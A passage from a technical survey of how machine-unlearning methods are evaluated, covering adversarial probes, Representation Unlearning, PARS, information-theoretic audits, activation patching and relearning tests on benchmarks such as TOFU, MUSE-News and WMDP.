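| 0.01 | 75.47% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

The adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the fresh classifier still identified the sentiment of at least 85% of reviews correctly. At a weight of 0.1, the fresh classifier did slightly better than it did without adversarial training. The adversary had failed to keep up with the encoder. The family of probes was not too small, because the fresh classifier had the same architecture as the adversary. The adversary's accuracy was measured on training data and the fresh classifier's on test data, which if anything should have favoured the adversary.

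Refitting the probe more often reduces the problem but takes more time. In *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022) note that adversarial losses and trained estimators of mutual information both require updating an extra network several times for each encoder update. Their alternative needs no extra network because it directly compares the activations for the two values of a hidden attribute, for instance using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure used in the noise term of Representation Noising.

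This comparison is related to mutual information, unlike the noise term. If the activations have the same distribution for both values of an attribute, they are independent of that attribute, and the mutual information is zero. The training loss estimates the distance between the two distributions from a finite batch, so a small value suggests independence but doesn't prove it. The method works much better for an attribute with two values than for free-text answers, because few of those answers would occur often enough to compare.

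### Representation Unlearning

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) avoids both the adversary and the trained estimator by assuming Gaussian distributions. It leaves the original image classifier unchanged and inserts a small map f between the penultimate layer and the head. The map turns each representation Z into a new one, Z′, which should keep Z's information about the retain set and contain no information about the forget set.

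For the retain set, the method requires I(Z′;Z|X_r) = 0, where X_r is a retained input. In a deterministic network X_r determines Z, so this condition holds for every map, even one that turns all representations into zeros, and does not ensure that Z′ keeps the information Z has about retained inputs. The correct condition would be I(X_r;Z|Z′) = 0, meaning that Z adds nothing about the input once Z′ is known.

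The loss that they derive is nevertheless sensible. They bound their quantity from above by a KL divergence between two distributions, one centred on the output of the map and the other on the original representation. If both are Gaussians with a variance of 1 in every direction, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The retain loss is therefore

L_r = ½ × average of ‖z_r − f(z_r)‖²

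It is zero only when the map leaves every retained representation unchanged.

For the forget set, the target is I(Z′;X_f) = 0. The derivation takes two steps:

1. The mutual information is at most the average KL divergence between the distribution of Z′ for each forgotten input and any fixed reference distribution. Almudévar and Ortega choose as the reference a mixture of Gaussians centred on the representations of the whole dataset.
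2. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average divergence from its components. Each component again gives half a squared distance.

The resulting loss compares every forgotten example with every example z_j in a batch from the full dataset:

L_f = ½ × average of ‖z_j − f(z_f)‖²

Let u be the output of the map for one forgotten example, and let z̄ be the average representation of the whole dataset. The cross terms cancel when averaged over j, which leaves

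average of ‖z_j − u‖² = ‖u − z̄‖² + average of ‖z_j − z̄‖²

The second term does not depend on the map, so the forget loss on its own is lowest when the map sends every forgotten example to the same point, the average representation z̄.

The leftover term keeps the bound far above zero even when the information has been removed. With 512 activations that each have a variance of 1, the loss cannot fall below 256 nats. The leftover term does not affect training, and using a single Gaussian centred on z̄ as the reference would remove it without changing the gradients. More seriously, the bound applies only to a version of Z′ with Gaussian noise added. The published algorithm adds no noise, so small differences between the outputs for forgotten examples could still identify those examples.

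Even if every forgotten example maps to the same point z̄, an observer who sees z̄ can tell that the input came from the forget set, as long as the retained examples stay where they were. When the forget set is one of ten equally common classes, membership in it carries 0.469 bits of information. If that class is "dog", a new head could learn to output "dog" at z̄, which recovers the label the developer wanted to remove. I(Z′;X_f) does not include this information because it is calculated only on forgotten examples, which is the same mistake as measuring information about a class using only data from that class.

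In practice, training balances the two losses, with a weight of 0.001 on the forgetting loss, so the collapse need not happen at z̄. In a two-dimensional demonstration with six classes, the forgotten cluster merged into its neighbours, which conceals the class better than collapsing to a separate point would.

A variant that Almudévar and Ortega call "zero-shot" works without the retain data. It uses the head's weight vector for each class in place of that class's representations, since features tend to cluster around those vectors late in training. Almudévar and Ortega tested both versions on three image datasets, removing one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first on the retained classes and then on the forgotten ones.

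| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 / 94.4 | 73.8 / 71.2 | 59.7 / 64.9 |
| Retrained reference | 94.1 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 1.1 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| Representation Unlearning | 93.5 / 1.9 | 73.4 / 0.2 | 58.7 / 0.6 |
| Zero-shot version | 93.2 / 4.0 | 69.3 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.5 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the standard version was 233 times faster than retraining, and the zero-shot version was 757 times faster. Several competing methods did much worse on the larger datasets, either failing to forget the target classes or hurting performance on the others.

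The results were weaker when the task was to forget a random 10% of the training data. Unlearning succeeds in this test if a membership inference attack is as accurate against the unlearned model as against the retrained reference. On CIFAR-10 the attack was 58.0% accurate against the original model, 57.7% after Representation Unlearning and 54.2% against the reference. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy rose slightly after unlearning, from 70.5% to 70.9%, compared with 68.7% for the reference. On both datasets the scores after unlearning were closer to those of the original model than to those of the reference, although Almudévar and Ortega describe them as close to those of retraining. The standard version covered more than half the distance from the original model's score to the reference's only on Tiny ImageNet.

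The encoder does not change, so the original Z still contains everything it did before, and anyone with the weights can remove the map. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this and limit their claim to users who can only query the model. In the standard version, the map and the head of a ResNet classifier are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single new linear head. Despite its name, the method then amounts to editing the last layer, much like head distillation. Almudévar and Ortega suggest training the whole encoder with the same losses instead, which would require far more computation.

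### Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression

Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the adversarial approach to language models and do change the encoder. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), appears in the same 2026 paper as their theorem about heads that ignore one direction. They designed PARS after finding that probes could generate supposedly forgotten text from a model's hidden layers.

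The inner optimisation fits a probe to each of several chosen layers. Each probe reads the activations at that layer and tries to predict the next token of the forget text. For network weights θ, the best probe weights are

φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises the total probe loss L_p(θ, φ)

The outer optimisation then updates the network:

min over θ of [L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/m) L_p(θ, φ*(θ))]

L_f makes the model's own output less likely to reproduce the forget text, L_r is the cross-entropy on the retain set, and m is the number of layers with probes. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss of the best probe. For L_f, Reisizadeh and colleagues use negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the forget text becomes unlikely.

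When the inner optimisation has fully converged, small changes to a probe do not affect its loss to first order, so the network's update can treat the probes as fixed. Raising L_p then reduces the information those probes can use. If a probe has not converged, the same update may raise L_p merely by exploiting the probe's errors, as in the 2018 experiments. A very powerful probe can memorise the forget text itself and achieve a low loss whatever the network has forgotten.

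In one test, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The forget set had 400 questions about 20 authors. The main score is the percentage of answers that a separate language model classified as implying the correct answer. To test relearning, they briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and measured the score again. The comparison included SimNPO, a simplified NPO; GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set; and RMU, which disturbs the activations on the forget set.

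| Model | Forget score | Forget score after relearning | Leakage over 64 sampled answers | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | – | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 31.9 | 80.5 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 75.9 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 34.7 |

PARS had the lowest forget score before relearning, but relearning raised its score by 7.4 points and plain NPO's by only 1.8, which left the two level. Suppressing the probes therefore gave no extra protection against relearning on this benchmark. Leakage over repeated sampling also stayed high, at 73.7 compared with 84.3 for the original model.

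PARS lowered a membership inference score to −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and no lower than −6.3 for any other method. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower values as better, but a score this extreme is not clearly a success. If a model assigns certain texts extremely low probability, an observer may be able to tell that someone trained it to avoid them. The comparison also has no retrained reference model to show what a normal score would be.

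The second test used MUSE-News, a benchmark in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model must forget a set of news articles. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article's opening matches the original text, and the knowledge score measures how many keywords from the correct answers the model produces. This comparison also included SURE, which aims to make unlearning survive rounding of the weights, and a version of NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), designed to resist relearning.

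| Model | Verbatim, before / after relearning | Knowledge, before / after relearning | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 / – | 63.7 / – | 55.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 / 73.2 | 53.4 / 57.1 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 / 41.5 | 41.3 / 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 / 78.9 | 47.1 / 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 / 39.5 | 38.7 / 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 / 41.3 | 42.3 / 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 / 26.8 | 40.1 / 45.3 | 41.7 |

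Here PARS did outperform SAM after relearning, with a verbatim score 35% lower and a knowledge score 10% lower. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which do not match the scores in its table. PARS also scored lowest on both benchmarks when Reisizadeh and colleagues used adversarial prompts to draw out the forgotten text, although its score on MUSE-News was only slightly lower than SAM's (0.093 versus 0.096).

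Relearning still raised the PARS model's verbatim score from almost zero to nearly half the original model's score. Some of the apparent forgetting was general damage, since knowledge of the retain set fell by 13.5 points while knowledge of the forget set fell by 23.6. The other methods reduced knowledge of the retain set by similar amounts. PARS added about two hours of training on each benchmark and needed 50% more GPU memory on TOFU and 15% more on MUSE-News. The published scores include no measure of variation between random seeds. In Representation Noising, that variation was large enough to determine whether the defence worked.

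## Probes: what can still be read from the activations

A network trained against a probe, as in PARS, can learn to defeat that probe, so an auditor trains a new one after unlearning has finished. The auditor freezes the model, chooses a layer and a target variable Y, and runs labelled examples through the model. They train the probe on some of the activations and test it on the rest, because a large probe can memorise any set of labels it trains on. They then repeat the procedure on a retrained reference, with the same data and the same kind of probe.

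The most important choice in designing a probe is what it should predict. The probe in the Representation Noising paper predicted whether a text was harmful, so its accuracy was weak evidence of whether the model could still write the text.

### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality turns a probe's error rate into a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose Y has K possible values and the probe guesses wrong with probability e. Someone who sees only the guess needs at most h(e) bits on average to learn whether it is right, where

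h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

If the guess is wrong, at most log₂(K − 1) further bits identify the true value. The guess is computed from Z, so Z leaves no more uncertainty about Y than the guess does:

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

If a probe is right 80% of the time on ten equally common classes, Z carries at least 1.97 of the possible 3.32 bits. For a label with two values the last term is zero, and 90% accuracy on a balanced label implies at least 0.531 bits, as in the coin example. If only one example in ten has the label, 90% accuracy implies nothing, because a probe that always answers "no" scores the same. The bound is then zero, since H(Y) = h(0.1). The test data must also include examples from outside the forgotten class.

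*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses a looser version that replaces h(e) with its maximum of 1 bit. For a two-valued label, the resulting lower bound on the error rate is never positive, so it implies nothing about I(Z;Y). The tighter form above does support the paper's argument that an accurate probe proves information is present.

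A failed probe gives no matching upper bound on I(Z;Y). At chance accuracy on a balanced label, Fano's inequality gives only I(Z;Y) ≥ 0, which is true of any representation. The probe may have had too few labels, too little training or the wrong form, like the linear predictor in the exclusive-or example.

### Telling memory from general ability

A probe's success can also be misleading, because the probe is trained on labelled examples and may learn the task itself. With enough labelled dogs, for example, it can learn to recognise dogs by combining the features for fur and legs that the classifier learned from other animals. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the full datasets, including the forgotten classes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent. SCRUB trains the model to depart from the original model's outputs on the forget set and to match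 them on the retain set.

| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained reference | Random labels | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 class | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

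The reference model never trained on the forgotten classes, yet probes on its activations did far better than chance in every row. For a single CIFAR-100 class, they did better than probes on the original model, so that row is not evidence against any unlearning method. The contrast is clearest for 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, probably because removing many classes leaves fewer related features for a probe to use instead.

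Language models have the same problem. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the TOFU benchmark, leaving out 5% of its invented authors. Given the preceding text, the model still correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the missing authors, because much of an answer follows from grammar or the wording of the question.

Comparison with the reference is therefore the most important control. Giving the probe less training data also helps, because the probe then has less chance to learn the class from that data and depends more on what the encoder already separates. Jeon and colleagues froze the encoders of several CIFAR-10 models, replaced the heads with random ones, and trained the new heads on 2% of the data. The reference reached at most 41% on the forgotten class, while three unlearned models, including one trained on random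 labels, exceeded 82%. With the full dataset, Gao and colleagues found a gap of only 15 points between the reference and the random-label model. The two groups trained their own models, but both used a ResNet-18 and tested the forgetting of one class.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) apply several other controls to text that language models have memorised, such as the MIT software licence. They train a linear probe to separate memorised passages from paraphrases of them, then test it on a passage left out of training, so it has to find something that memorised passages have in common. When the training labels were shuffled, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. A stricter control tested whether the probe could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorised. Its accuracy was about 80% in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, so differences in wording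 alone can produce a high score.

Rupa and Andy subtract this baseline and report the remaining gap. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, the gap averaged 0.323 across layers. The same network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, had a gap of 0.188, so more than half of the apparent sign of memorisation was present without any training.

They also warn that low scores can be misleading. After they trained Pythia-70M to hide the direction their probe used, a new probe misclassified every held-out passage. Reversing each answer would make it 100% accurate, so 0% accuracy does not show complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. However, this correction inflates the scores of useless probes. With shuffled labels and the best of five layers counted, about 5% of trials reached 0.929, the same score the original model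 got at its last layer.

Testing on one left-out passage at a time can produce the reversal by itself. If training has made the memorised passages and the paraphrases equal on average, then after one pair is left out, the remaining pairs differ on average in the opposite direction from the missing pair, and a probe trained on them gets that pair wrong. A score of 0% may then result from the test procedure, and doesn't necessarily mean that a probe could classify new passages.

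### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues build the comparison with the reference into a single score, the Information Difference Index (IDI). Here Y is 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. For each layer ℓ, they estimate I(Z_ℓ;Y) with InfoNCE. The critic has the same architecture as the layers after ℓ, starts from random weights and trains on the frozen activations. The family of predictors therefore includes the layers that an attacker could retrain. They then add up the differences from the reference:

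ID(model) = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ;Y) in the model − I(Z_ℓ;Y) in the retrained reference]

IDI = ID(unlearned model) / ID(original model)

An IDI of 1 means the unlearned model carries as much extra information as the original did, and an IDI of 0 means it carries no more than the reference. A negative IDI means it carries less than the reference, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

On CIFAR-10, every method tested made the model misclassify at least 98% of the images to be forgotten, but the IDI ranged from −0.35 to 1.01. The table shows results from some of the methods for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class and five ImageNet classes.

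| Method | How it works | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent teacher on the forget set | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | Trains the most relevant weights on random labels | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | Trains all weights on random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the retain set only | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 0.334 | 0.328 |
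| SCRUB | Departs from the original on the forget set | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | Retrains the last ten layers from scratch | −0.349 | −0.051 |
| COLA | Collapses and realigns the features | 0.010 | 0.040 |

On CIFAR-10, the models with the highest scores were also those whose new heads best recovered the class from 2% of the data. This agreement matters because a low InfoNCE estimate alone is weak evidence of removal. The rankings differ between datasets, though. SCRUB removed slightly more than the reference on CIFAR-10 but left half of the extra information on ImageNet.

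The IDI can be zero even when individual layers differ from the reference, because a surplus in one layer can cancel a deficit in another. I(Z;Y) can also be above zero when the IDI is zero.

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called COLA, short for "collapse and align". In the collapse phase, a contrastive loss trains the encoder on the retain set alone, pulling the features of same-class images together and pushing those of different classes apart. As the retained clusters tighten, the features of the forgotten class merge into the clusters of other classes. The alignment phase then trains the whole network on the retain set with ordinary cross-entropy loss so that the head fits the new features.

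COLA took 4.9 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 155 for retraining, and kept test accuracy within 0.3 points of the reference. Its new head recovered about as little of the forgotten class as the reference's did. COLA never uses the forget set, so its loss doesn't measure whether the forgotten features have collapsed. The evidence that they collapse comes from these experiments on image classes.

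Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent hides a class by turning the head's weight vector away from it, if the class averages stay fixed and are spaced symmetrically. They try to prevent this by tying each weight vector to the average feature of its class, so that unlearning has to change the features.

The results depend heavily on the unlearning method. UNSIR, which damages the model with adversarial noise and then repairs it on the retain set, benefited most from tied weights. A linear probe then recovered only 31% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, compared with 77% for the reference, although the model itself still recognised 13%. Random labels with tied weights barely worked. The model still classified 81% of the forgotten class correctly, and a probe reached 86%. Gao and colleagues write that the tied versions consistently leave less information than the reference does, but in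 their results only UNSIR does so in all six settings.

### How much retrained models differ from each other

A single retrained model may be an unusual reference, since retraining with another random seed gives different activations. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier ten times without one class and measured how much the ten models varied. They then checked whether seven unlearning methods produced models within that range.

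Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks by how similar each considers every pair of images. If the rows of A and B are the activations of two networks for the same images,

CKA = ⟨AAᵀ, BBᵀ⟩ / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖)

The similarity score equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. On the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Compared with the retrained models, the original model scored 0.58 and the SCRUB model scored 0.52, so by this measure unlearning moved the model further from retraining. Yong and colleagues also compared the average movement of the activations. On the forgotten class, SCRUB moved them in nearly the same direction as retraining (cosine 0.93), but on the retained classes it moved them in a partly opposite direction (cosine −0.28).

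Six of the seven methods fell outside the range of the retrained models on all six measures. The seventh fell outside the range on four measures and was inconclusive on two. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a check, passed five measures and was inconclusive on the other.

This is good evidence that the methods do not reproduce retraining, but it does not show that they left information behind. UNSIR had the lowest CKA, 0.02, because it had damaged the model so badly that it classified only 28% of the retained images correctly. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested CKA as a detector of forgotten knowledge in language models, using 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. When one model was picked at random from each group, CKA ranked the pair correctly only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

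### Splitting the information before and after unlearning

Goel and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the original. Their Y records whether an example belongs to the forget set. They split the original model's information about Y into a part that the unlearned model shares and a part that only the original has:

I(Z_original;Y) = shared information + information lost in unlearning

The shared information, called residual knowledge, is estimated by training a logistic-regression probe on the last hidden layer of each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is H(Y) minus the lowest loss the probes can reach under that constraint. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the estimate was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained reference.

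The reference's low score suggests that the probes did more than recognise names. The authors' names appear in the questions regardless of what the model has learned, so probes that only recognised names would have given the reference a high score too.

The shared and lost information should add up to the same total for every method, because each comparison uses the same original model. In the published figures for Llama, the estimated total ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. Errors of that size make the smaller differences between methods hard to trust.

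Residual knowledge was still a useful warning sign. Across model sizes, datasets and methods, its correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference score.

### RMU and generative probes

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It acts on the activations of one chosen layer, with the loss

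average of ‖Z_f − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖Z_r − Z_r⁰‖²

Z_f and Z_r are the new model's activations on forget and retain text, and Z_r⁰ are the original model's activations on the same retain text. The direction u is random but fixed, and c is a large number. The first term pushes activations on all hazardous text towards one distant point, and the second keeps activations on retain text close to the original model's. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares activations before and after RMU at layer 8. From that layer on, they change sharply and become much longer, as if the model added a large random vector whenever the topic was hazardous.

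Adding the same vector to every activation removes no information, because anyone can subtract it. Moving the activations of all hazardous inputs to exactly the same point would remove the information, but gradient descent normally only approaches such a point. The low score in the audit by Goel and colleagues is therefore puzzling. If RMU adds a large common vector to the activations of forget text, a probe should identify forget-set examples more easily.

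RMU also does well against linear probes that try to answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass, because a model only has to scramble the ranking of four answers at one position. They train generative probes, which write out a full answer from the activations of a single layer. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's head, trains on 80% of the forget set with the loss computed only on answer tokens, and is tested on the remaining 20%.

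| Benchmark | What the probe has to produce | Measure of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Answers about invented authors | Whether the answer implies the true one |
| MUSE-News | Continuations of articles and short factual answers | Overlap with the original text or keywords |
| WMDP (biology) | Free-form answers to the benchmark's questions | Rating from 1 to 4 by a language model |

On TOFU, the hidden layers of almost all the unlearned models leaked more than their outputs did. On MUSE-News, several methods reduced verbatim copying to nearly zero, but probes still recovered substantial parts of the articles from several layers. When asked the year of a celebrity's stag party, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a sharpness-aware version of NPO all gave the wrong year, but probes at layer 28 of each model gave the correct one, 2005.

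On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, RMU scored 31.2%, SimNPO 41.6% and NPO 42.5%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 25%. With generative probes the order reversed, and RMU leaked considerably more than the others.

A generative probe of this kind is still linear, because it has the same form as the model's head. It succeeds where the multiple-choice probe fails because it has a different target and much more supervision, with a label at every token of every answer. A large vector common to all hazardous text does not prevent this, since a trained head can learn to offset it.

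The supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could learn facts about an author from the training answers and reuse them in the test, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original but not with a retrained reference. Their results show that a trained head can extract more than the outputs reveal, but they don't show how much of that information the model learned from the forget set.

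### Passing activations to another model

Lee and colleagues use the original model as the decoder instead of training a probe. Their technique, activation patching, copies one model's activations into another partway through a computation. They copy activations from the retrained reference into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts a key name or phrase. The drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, Δ₁, measures how much that layer of the original contributes beyond what the reference has. They then do the same with activations from the unlearned model and call the drop Δ₂.

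If unlearning erased the knowledge at that layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the knowledge is intact, the original model can continue from the copied activations, so Δ₂ is near zero. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) is the average of Δ₂/Δ₁ over layers, limited to between 0 and 1 and weighted by Δ₁. It skips layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less, because the reference does as well there as the original. Comparing with the reference removes general ability from the score, and testing only key phrases removes most of the tokens that any model could guess.

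The score correctly ranked a model trained with the forget set against one trained without it 97% of the time, better than any of the 19 other measures. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of model was 0.77. The selected versions of RMU and NPO scored 0.67 and 0.62, so neither had erased the answers to the level of the reference.

Patching can also detect knowledge that is missed by the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's own head directly to intermediate layers. In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had to predict the phrase "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, but patching gave a UDS of 0.21, because the original model's later layers could still use activations that the head could not decode. In another model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, but names, titles and descriptions all scored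 below 0.05.

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse, copying activations from a model that could answer questions about the forgotten authors into one that had never been trained on them. Copying a single vector raised the second model's accuracy on answer tokens from 61% to 100%. This is unsurprising at the last layers, where the vector almost determines the output, but for many tokens copying at a much earlier layer was enough. The layers that turn such a vector into a word can evidently do so without training on the authors, so a method that alters only those layers leaves the answer in the activations.

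A low UDS is strong evidence that knowledge remains, because the original model has just used it. A high score is weaker evidence of erasure, because training may have only distorted the activations, for example by adding a large random vector. Such distortion can also disrupt the original model, and the resulting drop raises the score as erasure would.

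## Fine-tuning: how much of the removed ability returns

If unlearning has only distorted the activations, a little further training may restore the ability. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can recover knowledge that a probe misses. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU models, on which linear probes do poorly but carefully written prompts can still draw out the knowledge.

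A language model fine-tuned on enough questions about pathogens will answer some of them correctly even if it knew nothing about pathogens before. Its score after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret, because it combines knowledge that was already in the weights with knowledge learned from the new data.

### Recovery or fresh learning

In early studies, fine-tuning unlearned models on small amounts of the original forget data quickly restored the knowledge (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026). Deeb and Roger object that such tests lack a baseline. If a fact returns after 20 training steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model needs to learn it for the first time.

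Rupa and Andy edited various parts of a small model to suppress a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 0.90. This took one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. They conclude that the edits never removed the secret. A probe still detected it perfectly, which supports their conclusion, but the step count alone is weak evidence because a few steps might teach one short secret to any model. When they trained on data that did not contain the secret, its probability stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps.

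Fine-tuning can also teach things that the training data do not seem to contain. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, which is older than TOFU and so could not have known the answers, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. There are ten questions about each author, so unless the split kept those together, some of the gain may also come from overlap between questions about the same person. In either case, the gain would be mistaken for returned knowledge in a recovery test on these questions.

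In other cases the training data clearly contain too little to explain the result. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions originally, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set. Five examples cannot supply the answers to about 400 further questions, so much of the knowledge must have been in the weights. The model might also have learned to guess better, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores only 46% on this benchmark.

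*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) includes a test that rounds the weights to four bits, with no training. Rounding cannot add information about the forget set, so if scores rise on the forget set but not on a matched control set, that is evidence of recovery.

When a model could learn the answers from the fine-tuning data, the most useful control is to give the same training to a reference model that never saw the forget set. *Open-MMUnlearning* recommends comparing the two models at each training budget, because almost any model will learn the answers eventually. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) subtracts the reference model's score from the unlearned model's and calls the difference excess recoverability. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many combinations of method and forgotten class had a positive excess. On Tiny ImageNet, more combinations had no excess, so the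 reference model learned the class just as easily.

The two models may still start from different scores. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that removed this difference by training a capable model to behave like one that had never learned the ability. The model that had once been capable still regained the ability faster than the other model learned it.

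Auditors also need to track unrelated abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent badly damaged a 7-billion-parameter model. Relearning raised its score on the forgotten topic by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Relearning had partly repaired the model as a whole, so the 17-point gain is weak evidence about the targeted knowledge.

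### Testing on independent facts

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Training makes the weights θ depend on Y. An unlearning procedure U removes the fact if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

so that the unlearned weights would follow the same distribution whichever answer were true. This differs from I(Z;Y), which concerns activations. A transformer with random weights meets the weight-based standard, even though its activations carry as much information about the answers as the prompts do.

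Nobody can repeat pretraining in a world with different facts, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test:

1. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. They unlearn both sets.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

The model cannot learn the facts in V from T. But if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, training the model to state some of them again may bring back the rest.

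Deeb and Roger tested this mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Three of their datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that share facts. The fourth contains random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by blocking a single format.

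Their main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For pretrained knowledge, it was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dataset of years, the RMU model's accuracy after retraining stayed high even when unlearning was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%.

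The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one scored 57.2% after fine-tuning, the rate would be 88%, but only about 80% of the accuracy above guessing would have returned. Deeb and Roger also used accuracy on V to choose the best learning rate and stopping point, which raises the scores slightly. Neither effect is large enough to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

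The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. If the original model scores close to 100%, guessing alone gives a rate of about 25%, so very little of the removed knowledge returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts through superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but benchmarks like TOFU also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. Such benchmarks may therefore make removal look easier than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

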